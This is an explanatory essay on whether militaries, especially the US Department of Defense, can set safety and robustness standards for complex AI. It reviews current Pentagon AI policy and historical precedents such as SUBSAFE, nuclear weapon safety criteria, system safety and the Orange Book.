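# Can armed forces lead in setting safety and robustness standards for complex AI?

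## What is a military safety standard for AI?

A military safety standard for artificial intelligence (AI) is a stated requirement that a defence institution can use to judge an AI system or the process that produced it. It may appear in a law, a military order, a contract, or a non-binding document. Armed forces already use AI in work where errors can kill. It helps them find and strike targets faster and organise maintenance and supply, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026). The US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, also called the Department of War since September 2025) has claimed since its 2018 AI strategy to lead in making such systems safe. Whether any armed force can justify that claim depends on what counts as safe, how binding the standard is, and what it means to lead.

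### Accidents, robustness and evidence

An accident is unintended harm from a system used for its authorised purpose. If an air-defence battery classifies a friendly aircraft as an incoming missile and fires, that is an accident. If an officer turns the same battery on civilians, that is misuse, and if a saboteur corrupts its software, that is an attack.

The US Department of Defense has its own terms for accidents. *MIL-STD-882E, System Safety* (2012), its general standard for finding and reducing hazards in equipment, uses "mishap" for any event that results in unintentional death, injury, occupational illness, or damage to equipment, property or the environment. *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) uses a narrower term for weapons, "unintended engagement", which means the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to target. It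 includes collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow.

These definitions depart from civilian usage in two ways. First, the directive's causes of failure include jamming, decoys and enemy cyber-attack as well as coding errors and human mistakes, so a weapon that fires on the wrong target because an enemy fooled it has failed in the same sense as one with a bug. Second, under the directive, minimising failure "does not mean achieving the lowest possible level of risk by never engaging targets". MIL-STD-882E likewise treats system safety, the engineering discipline of finding hazards and reducing their risk, as a search for acceptable risk within the limits of effectiveness, time and cost. Acceptable risk is whatever the appropriate authority will accept without further mitigation, so whether a system is safe enough is partly a named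 official's decision, and another official could decide differently about the same system.

Robustness is a system's ability to keep performing acceptably when inputs or conditions differ from those used to build and test it. Suppose an image classifier learned to recognise tanks from summer photographs. It is robust if it still finds them both under snow and when the enemy has draped them in netting and parked inflatable copies alongside. Directive 3000.09 covers both cases by requiring weapons to work in realistic conditions "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures".

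Assurance is the evidence and argument that justify trusting a system to meet its requirements in use. Before a navy lets an uncrewed boat steer itself through a shipping lane, an officer has to sign off on it. That officer needs the hazard analyses, the records of sea trials, and a reason to think that trials in calm water help predict how the boat will behave in a storm.

Much of the evidence comes from test, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV), which checks whether a system matches its specification and does what its users need. For a gun meant to shoot down small drones, verification would check whether the tracker holds a target at the specified range. Validation would check whether a tired crew can protect a base with the gun, because meeting the specification does not guarantee this.

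All of this predates AI, and the complexity of AI systems strains it. That complexity has three sources. The first is learned behaviour. Engineers train the system on data instead of writing out its rules, so after an error there may be no faulty line of code to find. The second is the number of interacting parts, some of which may themselves be AI systems. The third is interaction between systems. The *Summary of the 2018 Department of Defense Artificial Intelligence Strategy* calls the results "emergent effects" and predicts that they will occur often in military settings.

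The last source is the open-ended task. A missile seeker performs one task, while a frontier model (a general-purpose AI model among the most capable available, usually from a commercial laboratory) may both draft supply orders and summarise intelligence. In December 2025 the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a platform meant to give 3 million personnel access to generative models, according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils 'Wartime Footing' for Military AI in Strategy Document*. Nobody can list in advance all the uses that so many people will find for a chatbot, which is hard to reconcile with the Pentagon's own principle of reliability, under which AI should have "explicit, well-defined uses" and be tested within them.

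### Who can enforce a standard, and who can waive it

Published principles are the least binding kind of military safety standard for AI. In February 2020 the Secretary of Defense adopted five ethical principles for the Pentagon's AI: it should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Governable means, among other things, that people can switch the AI off when it misbehaves. The Defense Innovation Board's *DIB AI Principles supporting document* describes serious preparation, with two practical exercises with Pentagon leaders and personnel, 13 meetings of a working group that included partner countries, and dozens of interviews. But a principle alone provides for no inspections or penalties. Only the leaders who adopted it can enforce it, and they or their successors can let it lapse without issuing a formal waiver.

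Guidance is more specific but hardly more binding. The Department of Defense's *Unmanned Systems Safety Guide for DoD Acquisition* advises program managers and engineers on designing uncrewed systems to prevent mishaps. A manager can depart from such advice without a waiver, though a superior may ask why.

A technical standard describes a method in enough detail for someone to check whether a team followed it. MIL-STD-882E has eight steps. The team documents its approach, identifies hazards, rates the risk of each, chooses ways to reduce it, carries them out, verifies that they worked, gets the remaining risk accepted, and monitors risk throughout the system's life. The rating combines severity with probability. A mishap that could kill someone is "catastrophic", and if the engineers judge it "remote", meaning unlikely but possible in the life of the item, the risk is rated "serious". An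 official with the right authority must then accept that risk before anyone is exposed to it, and a representative of the users must concur.

Even so, the document has no force over a supplier until a solicitation or contract requires it. A contract that names the standard without listing particular tasks makes only the definitions and general requirements mandatory, and a program can use different risk categories if it obtains formal approval. (The wording here is that of 2012. AcqNotes, a reference site on defence purchasing, dates the current version to September 2023.)

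A contract clause makes a document binding on a company. The government enforces the clause as a buyer does, by refusing delivery, withholding payment or ending the contract, and the parties can waive it by agreeing to amend the contract. A Pentagon instruction on software that took effect on 8 September 2026 works partly through such clauses. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*, suppliers of approved AI coding services must guarantee by contract that they will not use government data or prompts to train public models, and must let designated officials audit use of the service. Clauses can also limit what the buyer may do. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, wanted its contract to rule out fully autonomous weapons and surveillance of Americans. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth answered that the company must permit any use the Pentagon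 deemed lawful, according to the Associated Press.

A binding directive is an order within the Department of Defense. Directive 3000.09 applies to every Pentagon component and covers autonomous weapon systems, which can select and engage targets without further human intervention once activated. Certain weapons need the approval of three senior officials before development and again before fielding. The department enforces the directive through its own chain of command, not through an outside regulator. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need.

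A directive also applies only to what its definitions cover. This one excludes cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms and anything that is not a weapon system. A language model that summarises intelligence for a targeting staff would seem to fall outside it, although an error in the summary could lead to the wrong strike. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) describes the lack of any agreement on the meaning of the central term, "autonomous weapons", as a "critical gap".

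The power to waive requirements grew much wider in 2026. Hegseth's January AI strategy created a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and, according to GovCIO Media, may waive any non-statutory requirement that slows the delivery of AI. That wording covers guidance, technical standards and directives. On 28 September 2026 Hegseth also used his command authority to limit safety reviews, in a memorandum meant to speed up the fielding of counter-drone weapons. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that the services may not repeat a review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk, and that commanders should weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the weapon. There is a fair case for sparing a tested system a duplicate review, but a defence ministry can use the same authority to remove safety rules as quickly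 as it imposes them.

A federal statute ranks above all of these. Only Congress can repeal it, and officials can waive its terms only where Congress has allowed them to. Courts enforce it, as does Congress through budgets and oversight. Legislating is slow, which is a real drawback when the technology changes from month to month. The executive branch issued the principles, the guide, the directive and the software instruction, so a later secretary or president can rewrite them. In June 2026, President Trump ordered an update of the autonomous weapons policy through the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026).

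In practice, the forms depend on one another. Directive 3000.09 incorporates both the five ethical principles and MIL-STD-882E, which gives them a force inside the department that neither has alone. A rewrite of the directive could remove that force.

### Three meanings of leadership

A defence ministry can lead on safety by setting rules for its own forces. Command authority is enough for this. Evidence of such leadership would be that the rules exist, people follow them and they prevent accidents.

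A military can also lead by shaping what suppliers build. Its authority over them is limited, because a company may have far more civilian customers than military ones and may design for them. The Pentagon conceded in its 2018 strategy that private firms and universities were at the forefront of modern AI. It has to influence companies' products through money, contract terms, and access to data and problems that the companies want.

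A military can also set an example that civilian regulators or other states adopt. It needs no power over them, but they have to be able to see the standard and have some reason to believe it works.

A force can lead in one of these senses but not another, so asking whether armed forces "lead" isn't much use without saying which sense is meant. A secret testing regime might protect a country's own troops very well without anyone else learning from it. A well-drafted set of principles might spread to a dozen foreign ministries even though the force that wrote them neglects them.

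### The Pentagon's claim to lead

The Pentagon's claim to lead in AI safety dates from its 2018 AI strategy, whose unclassified summary it released in February 2019. *DOD Takes Strategic Approach to Artificial Intelligence* (Cronk, 2019), published by the department's own news service, lists "leading in military ethics and AI safety" as one of the strategy's five lines of effort. Military Embedded Systems reported that officials went further and spoke of leading "the nation and world" in the field. Before the summary's release, some Google employees had protested against the company's work on Project Maven, a programme to analyse drone video automatically, and Google had decided not to renew the contract. MeriTalk linked the strategy's attention to ethics with this unease among partners the Pentagon needed.

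The Department of Defense backed the slogan with commitments. It promised to fund research into AI that is less prone to accidents and unexpected behaviour and more resistant to hacking and spoofing. It also promised to pioneer new approaches to TEVV and share them, for civilian as well as military systems. It would share its safety procedures to encourage responsible use by other nations, and argue for global military AI guidelines. These promises concern its own forces and its example to others, and the department said much less about what it would require of suppliers. The Center for Public Integrity, an investigative news organisation, noted that the military undertook to use AI only when safe but did not precisely define "safe" in the summary.

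*DoD Announces Update to DoD Directive 3000.09, 'Autonomy In Weapon Systems'*, published in January 2023, commits the Department of Defense to being a "transparent global leader" in responsible policies for military autonomy and AI. Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks said the update would help the United States remain the world leader in safety as well as in building and fielding new systems. The word "remain" implies that the department had already achieved the leadership it had earlier promised.

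Critics doubted both the safety and the transparency of the new directive. Human Rights Watch (2023) judged it an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks of autonomous weapons, and little different from the 2012 version. Experts interviewed in Breaking Defense's *DoD's clarified AI policy flashes 'green light' for robotic weapons* (2023) thought the review process was clearer but still banned no class of weapon. The lack of a ban need not make the policy unsafe, since a demanding review could in principle stop every unsafe design.

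Outsiders could not tell whether the senior review created by the 2012 directive had stopped any weapon. Human Rights Watch cited a 2019 Congressional Research Service report that found no weapon known to have gone through that review. Five days after the "transparent global leader" announcement, a Pentagon official told civil society groups at a briefing that he could not comment on individual weapons. Reviews may still have taken place, but the lack of public information weakens the claim to set an example, because other states cannot copy or trust a process whose results they never see.

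The tone has since changed. The Department of War (2026) headed its January strategy memorandum "Accelerating America's Military AI Dominance", and Defense One headlined its report *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon's new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026). Hegseth's instructions on rebuilding military work around AI did call for standards, but these were "AI fitness standards", as quoted by AFCEA, an association for defence communications professionals. A unit would meet them by adopting AI, whether or not it had made the AI safe.

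Observers disagree about how the June presidential memorandum affected this course. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) presents it as a decisive shift from putting governance first to putting speed first. Klare's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (2026) reads it alongside an executive order on AI security from the same week and sees the administration growing more careful after a permissive start. The memorandum supports both readings, since it pairs faster adoption with a policy framework that includes assurance and accountability. Crowell & Moring (2026), a law firm that advises contractors, expects that framework to become contract requirements for companies and warns that the coming revision of the autonomous weapons policy might radically change the American approach.

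## Have armed forces set effective safety standards before?

Armed forces set safety standards for complex machinery decades before the Pentagon claimed to lead on AI. Four American efforts left enough evidence to judge how well they worked. The Navy certifies its submarines against flooding, and the government holds nuclear weapons to numerical limits on the risk of accidental detonation. The Air Force's early missile programmes produced the discipline of system safety. The fourth, a computer security standard nicknamed the Orange Book, was the least successful, and it is the closest precedent for a defence standard on commercial AI.

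### Submarines after the Thresher

On 10 April 1963 the submarine USS Thresher sank during a deep test dive off the north-eastern United States, killing all 129 people aboard. *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan* (Sullivan, 2003) gives the Navy's reconstruction, which he presented to Congress as head of the office responsible for the technical requirements of submarine safety. Investigators never established the exact cause, but they knew that the boat had about 3,000 silver-brazed pipe joints exposed to full sea pressure. During its last shipyard visit, workers had tested 145 of these by ultrasound, then a new technique, on the understanding that the tests would not delay the ship. Fourteen per cent were substandard, which implied more than 400 bad joints across the boat. The Navy believes that at least one joint failed and flooded the engine room, that salt spray short-circuited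 the electrics and shut down the reactor, and that ice then blocked the air system used to empty the ballast tanks.

The warning was available before the dive, but apparently nothing required anyone to act on it. Within two months the Navy created the Submarine Safety Program (SUBSAFE), and in December 1963 it issued the certification criterion that is still the programme's basis.

SUBSAFE covers only the structures and systems that keep water out and let the boat recover from flooding. Other programmes deal with fire, weapons and the reactor. The Navy certifies the design, material, fabrication and testing of SUBSAFE systems and structures using what it calls objective quality evidence, such as weld forms, pressure-test results and records of approved deviations, each signed by the person who did the work. Shipyards must keep these records for the life of the submarine. The Navy has no basis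 for certifying even a good weld if its record is missing. After delivery, anyone who opens a certified system for maintenance must document and sign for its return to a certified condition.

Three separate offices take part in the decision to let a boat sail. One has authority over the technical requirements, one manages the programme and is responsible for its cost and schedule, and one runs safety audits. The programme manager presents the evidence to a senior certifying official with the other two present, and any of them can stop the process until someone resolves the problem. They hold this review before sea trials and again before unrestricted operations. The Navy also binds private shipyards to these rules through its contracts.

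By Sullivan's count, the Navy lost sixteen submarines to non-combat causes between 1915 and 1963, about one every three years. In the next forty years it lost one, USS Scorpion, which sank in 1968 with 99 men aboard and had not been certified under SUBSAFE. Orzalli, a retired rear admiral who chaired SUBSAFE's oversight committee, reports fifty years without the loss of a certified boat. At the old rate, the Navy would have lost sixteen or seventeen submarines in that time. The comparison somewhat overstates SUBSAFE's effect because it sets modern nuclear submarines beside boats from the First World War. Better hulls and training must account for part of the improvement, though probably not all of it.

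The programme also declined while its record stayed clean. Reviews in 1985 and 1986 found complacency "fostered by past success", and people had started to treat standards as goals instead of hard requirements. No certified submarine had sunk, so a count of losses would not have revealed the problem. It was found by auditors who inspected the work, from a safety and quality office that the Navy had made an independent organisation only in September 1985, twenty-two years into the programme. Their findings, together with a number of breakdowns in certified components, led the Navy to order the senior review that exposed the complacency.

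SUBSAFE has also led by example outside the Navy. NASA began an exchange with the submarine programme in August 2002, before the loss of the space shuttle Columbia, and NASA's *NNBE Interim Report* (2002) describes plans for NASA staff to observe a certification audit. According to Sullivan, nearly all of the early exchange was the Navy explaining its practices to NASA.

### One in a million, given an accident

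A nuclear weapon should always work when its owners want it to and never go off otherwise. The two aims conflict, because a safety device that blocks an accidental detonation might also block an intended one. Weaver's *One in a Million, Given the Accident* describes how American designers dealt with this conflict. Weaver is an engineer at Sandia National Laboratories, which designs the safety components, so this is an insider's account, though a fairly frank one.

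Crews kept the core of early nuclear bombs apart from the rest of the weapon until shortly before use, a simple precaution that meant a crash could not cause a nuclear explosion. In the late 1950s designers moved to sealed weapons with the nuclear material already inside, which depended on switches for safety. On 24 January 1961 a B-52 carrying two hydrogen bombs broke apart over Goldsboro, North Carolina. On one bomb, the break-up and fall damaged or activated three of the four safety mechanisms. Only a low-voltage switch prevented a nuclear detonation, and shorted wires had sometimes caused switches of that type to close.

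One protection against such accidents is one-point safety. An implosion bomb works by firing explosive all around its core at once, squeezing it evenly. If the explosive in a one-point-safe weapon detonates from any single point, as in a crash or fire, the uneven forces tear the assembly apart (Crawford, 2023). The blast can still kill bystanders and scatter radioactive material. Citizendium's *One-point safe criterion* puts the permitted nuclear yield at the equivalent of two kilograms of explosive, and reports that the first one-point safety test of a fully assembled bomb, in 1957, yielded the equivalent of 55 tons.

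Officials also had to decide what risk was acceptable, and their early attempts went badly. One Pentagon study assumed that the public would tolerate accidental nuclear explosions about as often as major natural disasters, and arrived at limits of one in 100,000 per year for hydrogen bombs and one in 125 per year for atomic bombs. By the late 1960s, agencies were calculating risk in different ways. Some gave the chance that an accident would cause a detonation, while others multiplied that by the chance of an accident. It was often unclear whether a figure applied to one weapon or all of them, or to a year or a lifetime.

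In 1968 Carl Walske, the defence secretary's assistant for atomic energy, set numerical limits on the risk of accidental nuclear detonation. Before a weapon received its arming signal, the probability that faulty components would cause a detonation could not exceed one in a billion over the weapon's lifetime in normal conditions, or one in a million per accident in abnormal conditions such as a crash or fire. If the weapon's explosive was set off at a single point, the chance of a nuclear detonation had to be below one in a million. The criteria specified the unit of measurement as well as the limit, so it was possible to judge whether a design complied.

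They included no method for proving compliance. To show by testing alone, with 95 per cent confidence, that a failure is rarer than one in a million, engineers would need about three million trials without a failure. Thirty accidents without a detonation would show, at the same confidence, only that the probability was below roughly one in ten. Sandia's safety department concluded that past survival was weak evidence about future accidents, and began burning and crushing components to see what happened. Circuit boards melted and shorted to unexpected places, and wires from opposite sides of a warhead came into contact. The department filled a room with the burned boards and showed it to visiting officials.

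This work led to a design approach called Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety, which tries to make a weapon behave predictably even in an unpredictable accident. Barriers keep stray electrical energy away from the parts needed for detonation. Energy can pass only through a "strong link", a switch that responds to a complex signal pattern extremely unlikely to arise by chance. The switch locks permanently if it receives a wrong pattern. Since no barrier survives every fire, designers also include a "weak link", a part needed for detonation that fails at a lower temperature than the barriers, so a fire disables the weapon before the barriers fail.

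Designers then combine several such subsystems. If two protections each fail once in a thousand accidents, and they fail independently, the chance that both fail is 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million. Each part only has to meet a target that engineers can realistically test. But this calculation fails if one event can defeat both protections. Suppose one accident in 100,000 involves a kind of fire that does so. The combined risk is about eleven in a million, eleven times the limit, even though each part passes its test. Weaver warns that true independence becomes harder to achieve as designs grow more complex.

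Enforcement was slow. The Department of Defense sets the criteria, and the Department of Energy, a civilian body that runs the weapons laboratories, implements them during design. The armed services worried about cost and reliability, and the Army had earlier resisted extra switches on its missile warheads. In 1990, more than two decades after Sandia's engineers first recommended the new approach, only half of the stockpile had it. *Nuclear weapon safety*, a summary of an expert panel's findings, concluded that most weapons then in service would have to be modified or retired to meet modern criteria.

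There was no accidental nuclear detonation before the criteria and there has been none since, so the record cannot show that the standard worked. Accidents that could test it have also become rarer. The Air Force stopped keeping nuclear-armed bombers in the air the day after a B-52 crashed at Thule, Greenland, in January 1968, and Weaver dates the most recent nuclear weapon accident to 1980. The case for the criteria rests mainly on engineering, because they forced designers to find out how components behaved in fires, and the findings led to changes in the weapons. Outsiders have largely accepted this. The Los Alamos Study Group's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* considered the arsenal of the mid-1990s fully protected against accidental nuclear explosion, but noted that fire could still scatter plutonium and that changes in deployment were among the best remedies.

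### How missiles gave rise to system safety

To develop its first long-range missiles quickly, the Air Force designed the missiles, built the launch sites and trained the crews at the same time. It called this practice concurrency and, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, used it on all its ballistic missiles. Concurrency saved years, but it also meant that hazards could arise between one contractor's equipment and another's, where neither contractor would look for them.

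The Minuteman missile, which crews could fire within minutes, also raised the worry of a launch that nobody had ordered. Papers listed in the redacted *Fletcher Committee Report* (2016) show that officials acted quickly on this in 1961. The Air Force set terms of reference for a study of Minuteman flexibility and safety on 26 July. A directive on protection against unauthorised launch went to Boeing on 14 August, and by the end of that month a contractor had a preliminary study of protection against inadvertent launch.

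Engineers at Bell Telephone Laboratories devised fault tree analysis in 1961 and 1962 as part of the Minuteman work. The analyst starts from the event to prevent, such as an unwanted launch, and works backwards through everything that could cause it. The probabilities of two failures multiply if both must happen and they are independent, and roughly add if either is enough. Suppose a launch needs both a false command, with a chance of one in 10,000, and a failed lock, with a chance of one in 1,000. The chance of both is one in ten million. If a stray current could also fire the engine directly, with a chance of one in 100,000, a launch from that cause is a hundred times more likely, so the money should go towards preventing it rather than towards a better lock.

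The Air Force wrote these ideas into a requirement for its ballistic missile contractors in 1962 and extended them to other systems the next year. In 1969 the Pentagon issued MIL-STD-882, an earlier version of the hazard standard it uses now. Engineers had previously learned about hazards mostly by investigating crashes. The new rules required contractors to look for hazards while the design could still change, and the government could enforce this through the contract.

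The result is harder to quantify. Serious accidents continued after the first requirements appeared. In February 1964 an Atlas missile blew up in its silo near Roswell, New Mexico, an event that a missile crew member recalls in *579th SMS* (Kane, 1999). In August 1965 a fire killed 53 workers in a Titan II silo in Arkansas. Time's *Toll of a Titan* called it the worst disaster in American missile history and said the most likely theory was a spark from a diesel generator near men working on the hydraulics. Both silos belonged to programmes that began before the new discipline, so the accidents are weak evidence against it, but there is no before-and-after comparison like the Navy's to support it. Civil aviation and nuclear power later adopted fault trees, so the armed forces did lead in that sense, although this doesn't show how many accidents the method prevented.

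### The Orange Book

In the 1960s computers began to serve many users at once, and the armed forces wanted to keep secret and unclassified data on the same machine without leaks. A panel advising the Air Force estimated in 1972 that lacking such computers cost $100 million a year. It also reported that testers had succeeded whenever they tried to break the security of existing systems. The Pentagon first paid research contractors to build secure systems. In the late 1970s, according to *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (Lipner 2015), it decided instead to publish criteria and have companies build ordinary commercial products to meet them.

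The criteria appeared in August 1983 as the Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria, and the Pentagon reissued them in 1985. People called the document the Orange Book after its cover, and the NIST (1985) catalogue entry lists companion guides also named after colours. The central distinction is between discretionary security, where a user decides who may see a file, and mandatory security, where the machine labels every file and user. Under mandatory security, a person with only a "secret" clearance cannot open a "top secret" file even if its owner wants to share it.

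There were seven classes, each adding to the one below. The counts in the table are sums of Lipner's yearly figures and include repeat evaluations of new versions.

| Class | Name | Main addition | Evaluations completed, 1984–98 |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | Minimal protection | None | – |
| C1 | Discretionary security | Users control access to their files | 1 |
| C2 | Controlled access | Audit records; no leftover data in new files | 32 |
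| B1 | Labelled security | Mandatory labels on users and files | 28 |
| B2 | Structured protection | A formal model of the security policy | 6 |
| B3 | Security domains | A convincing argument that the specification fits the model | 5 |
| A1 | Verified design | Formal verification of the design with approved tools | 4 |

Under the Orange Book, the Pentagon's criteria for computer security, vendors were expected to enter at class C2 and move up to higher classes, but most stayed at C2. Only 15 of the 76 evaluations were at B2 or above, the classes the Pentagon had cared about most.

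A centre within the National Security Agency (NSA), the signals intelligence service, ran the evaluations. Teams from government and federally funded research centres examined each product and made the final decision on its class. Vendors who had helped shape the criteria soon disagreed with the evaluators about what the wording meant. An early draft had named IBM's RACF, a security add-on for mainframes, as an example of a C2 candidate. Evaluators rated it C1 in 1984, apparently because it did not ensure that new files were free of old data. In an online forum, one participant defined "security relevant" as "anything which the evaluation community feels may be relevant to system security". Evaluators also began to demand more design documentation for C2 and B1 products than the criteria required, so companies hired people to write documents that their own engineers never used.

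The top class, A1, was harder still. MacKenzie and Pottinger (1997), in *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust*, cite a contemporary estimate that trained specialists could verify perhaps two to six lines of program code per working day, and that fewer than 200 people had the skills. SCOMP, a Honeywell system that was the first to reach A1, had a security core of about 10,000 lines. At that pace, one specialist would have needed roughly 1,700 to 5,000 working days to verify it. The Pentagon therefore asked for proof only that the design matched the security model, not that the code matched the design. Boyer and Moore, two leading researchers in automated proof, called this a travesty, arguing that a program deserves no trust until someone has shown that it matches its design. Peter Neumann, another computer scientist, replied that proving everything was hopeless when products changed so fast,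 and that checking the design was the quickest way to find serious flaws. Neumann's position seems more practical, but it means that even an A1 certificate did not prove that the running system matched its design.

Companies had little commercial reason to seek high security ratings. Honeywell's SCOMP sold fewer than 30 copies and never broke even. When Honeywell considered a successor, its marketing staff estimated that an A1 rating would enlarge the market by at most 5 per cent compared with B3, and the company dropped the formal work. Banks cared more about preventing unauthorised changes to data than about keeping it secret, and had no use for military clearance labels. Government buyers issued tenders with strict security requirements, then weakened or waived them. Export controls prevented many foreign sales.

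Delays made these problems worse. Blacker, a set of devices for securing a defence network, reached A1 in 1991 after five years of evaluation. Digital Equipment Corporation conceived its own A1 system in 1981, but the system was not ready for full outside trials until late 1989. By then customers had largely moved from shared machines to workstations, and Digital cancelled the product in 1990. MacKenzie and Pottinger describe a vicious circle in which evaluation made secure products expensive and out of date, buyers chose newer and less secure ones, and the shrinking market raised unit costs further.

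The Pentagon responded by aiming for a lower rating. A 1987 policy, with the slogan "C2 by '92", required agencies that handled national security information to use C2 systems, and evaluations increased. But the rating could mean little in practice. In 1996, the C2 rating of Microsoft's Windows NT applied only to a machine with no network connection and its floppy drive disabled. Schaefer notes in *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?* that the classes were explicitly aimed at standalone computers, just as offices were networking theirs.

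Other countries wrote their own criteria, so vendors had to have their products evaluated twice. In 1999 an international scheme, the Common Criteria, replaced them all. Researchers looking for vulnerabilities then showed that evaluated products withstood attack no better than others. In 2014 the American branch of the scheme replaced broad evaluations of operating systems with narrow tests of particular features, because the security benefit of the broad evaluations did not justify their cost.

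Lipner concludes that the Orange Book's negatives outweigh its positives. He is unusually well placed to judge but hardly neutral, since he reviewed drafts of the book and, as a manager at Digital, cancelled its A1 product. He grants that most major vendors sought C2 ratings and that the features C2 required are now common, although they might have spread anyway. *Musings on a Book of Orange* (2013), by a security specialist, is more favorable. It says the fixed packages of requirements were well thought out but fitted other kinds of product badly.

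The most worrying part of this history for AI is that the Pentagon did many things right. It consulted industry, published clear classes, set up an expert evaluator, and eventually made a rating a condition of purchase. But it was too small a customer to change how companies built their main products, and the technology changed before its evaluators could finish their work.

### The Perry memorandum

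In 1994 the Pentagon largely stopped telling suppliers how to work. *Specifications & Standards* (Department of Defense, 1994), a memorandum that Defense Secretary William Perry signed on 29 June, argued that the department needed more access to the best commercial technology. Buyers were to state the performance they wanted and leave the method to the supplier. If that was not enough, they were to use a non-government standard. A Pentagon memorandum reposted by Bassman in *Use of Ada* quotes the order that buyers use military standards only "as a last resort, with an appropriate waiver". This reversed the earlier practice, in which managers had to justify leaving a military standard out.

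Perry argued that military specifications had isolated the defence industry, raised costs and left weapons with older technology than shops were selling, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Perry Begins Overhaul of Defense Procurement*. Officials had tried to cut back the specifications for more than 20 years with "only modest success", according to *Acquisition Reform* (1994), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO. Perry's attempt went further. The department screened over 30,000 documents and had cancelled or deactivated more than 4,000 by the time of *Embracing World Class Standards*, a Pentagon paper on the reform. Perry later extended the change to existing contracts.

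It is less clear whether the reform worked. The *Performance Requirements Study* (1999) found much anecdotal evidence of efficient purchases but concluded that it was too early to judge most of the cases it examined. The National Academies found good results in many areas, with standards for materials and processes as an exception. That exception matters for safety because a buyer can often measure performance on delivery, while a bad weld or a contaminated alloy may go undetected for years. The Pentagon kept the system safety standard through the reform, but the next edition dropped the detailed tasks that a contract could impose, and the Pentagon restored them only in 2012.

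The memorandum makes sense given the Orange Book, which had shown how little a military buyer could do to redirect a commercial industry. Because of the memorandum, a defence official who wants special safety requirements for commercial AI now faces a presumption against them.

### Are accidents normal?

Charles Perrow, a sociologist, argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that a system that is both interactively complex and tightly coupled, such as a nuclear power station, will eventually have a serious accident because of its structure, however well people run it. In an interactively complex system, small failures can combine in ways that nobody foresaw and that operators cannot understand at the time. In a tightly coupled system, steps follow one another so fast that there is no slack for recovery. Adding safety devices may not help, because each one brings new interactions. Tight coupling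 also requires central control and drilled obedience, while unforeseen failures require people on the spot who are free to improvise. Perrow doubted that an organisation could have both.

A group at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, studied air traffic control, a nuclear power utility and US Navy aircraft carriers, and asked why organisations with such dangerous work had so few disasters. Their explanation, usually called high-reliability theory, was that these organisations had leaders who put safety first, backup for both equipment and people, constant training, and a willingness to let junior staff act on what they saw. On a carrier, a low-ranking sailor who spots a hazard can halt flight operations. Admiral Bowman made a similar argument to Congress in *Statement of Admiral F. L. “Skip” Bowman*, crediting a culture of safety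 with 55 years of success in the Navy's nuclear propulsion programme. SUBSAFE, with its annual training and its three offices that can each stop a certification, fits the theory well.

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan tested the two theories against the history of American nuclear command. He chose a case that should have favoured the optimists, because the nuclear forces had money, discipline and strong reasons to avoid mistakes, and had never had an accidental detonation or started an accidental war. He found a long series of near misses. On 25 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at an intruder on the fence, apparently a bear. The alarm spread to other bases, and at Volk Field in Wisconsin faulty wiring set off the wrong signal, which sent pilots to their nuclear-armed interceptors. An officer drove onto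 the runway to stop them. In November 1979 a training scenario entered the live warning system, which then falsely showed a large Soviet missile attack.

Sagan best illustrates Perrow's point about safety devices with the Thule crash. The B-52 that crashed there had been circling to watch the early-warning radar, so that commanders could tell a broken radar link from a Soviet attack. A crash that destroyed the radar, or set off a bomb near it, could have looked like the attack that the flight was meant to help rule out. Sagan also found that the organisations learned poorly. They tended to blame operators, protect their reputations and keep embarrassing details from one another. Weaver cites Sagan's book for a similar failing among those in charge of the weapons, who assumed that careful design and strict procedure were enough.

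La Porte replied in 1994 that Sagan had attacked a straw man. He said the Berkeley researchers had described how certain organisations kept failures rare, and had never claimed that a recipe existed for preventing them altogether. He and Rochlin saw the two theories as largely complementary. Near misses are also hard to interpret as evidence. Sagan counts Volk Field as a failure that luck kept from getting worse, but a defender of high reliability can point out that an officer noticed the mistake and stopped the aircraft, as backup is meant to do. Settling the disagreement would require knowing how often such interventions fail, and nobody has enough cases to estimate that.

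In 2009, the engineer Nancy Leveson and colleagues also criticized both sides for treating reliability and safety as the same thing. A system can cause an accident even when every component works as specified, if the specification was wrong or the components interact badly. This objection probably matters most for AI, because a learned system has no complete specification. Speed also matters. The Volk Field officer had time to reach the runway, whereas the crews of the Patriot batteries that shot down allied aircraft in 2003 had seconds.

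### What the successes had in common

SUBSAFE and the nuclear criteria share three conditions. The first is a narrow and fairly stable technology. SUBSAFE covers only flooding and recovery, and the nuclear criteria concern one event, a detonation that nobody ordered. Engineers could learn how pipes and switches fail, and what they learned stayed true for decades. The Navy has since applied SUBSAFE to submarines with fly-by-wire controls, so the program can cover some software, but only where it affects flooding or recovery. The Orange Book also addressed a clear problem, secrecy on shared computers, but the computers changed before the evaluations were finished.

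The second condition is an independent authority, though the evidence for it is mixed. The nuclear laboratories answered to a civilian department and pressed for changes that the armed services resisted. In the submarine programme, people with no responsibility for the schedule could stop a boat from sailing, but the Navy made its safety office independent only after SUBSAFE had gone two decades without losing a certified boat. Independence was also not enough on its own. The Orange Book's evaluators were independent of the vendors and had real power over ratings, but companies responded by avoiding the higher classes.

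The Navy and the weapons designers also had control over the product, which the Orange Book's evaluators lacked. Nobody else buys American nuclear submarines or warheads, so a supplier that thought certification was bad for business could not sell to someone else instead. This difference explains the Orange Book's failure at least as well as any of the other conditions do, but two successes are too few to show how much it mattered compared with them.

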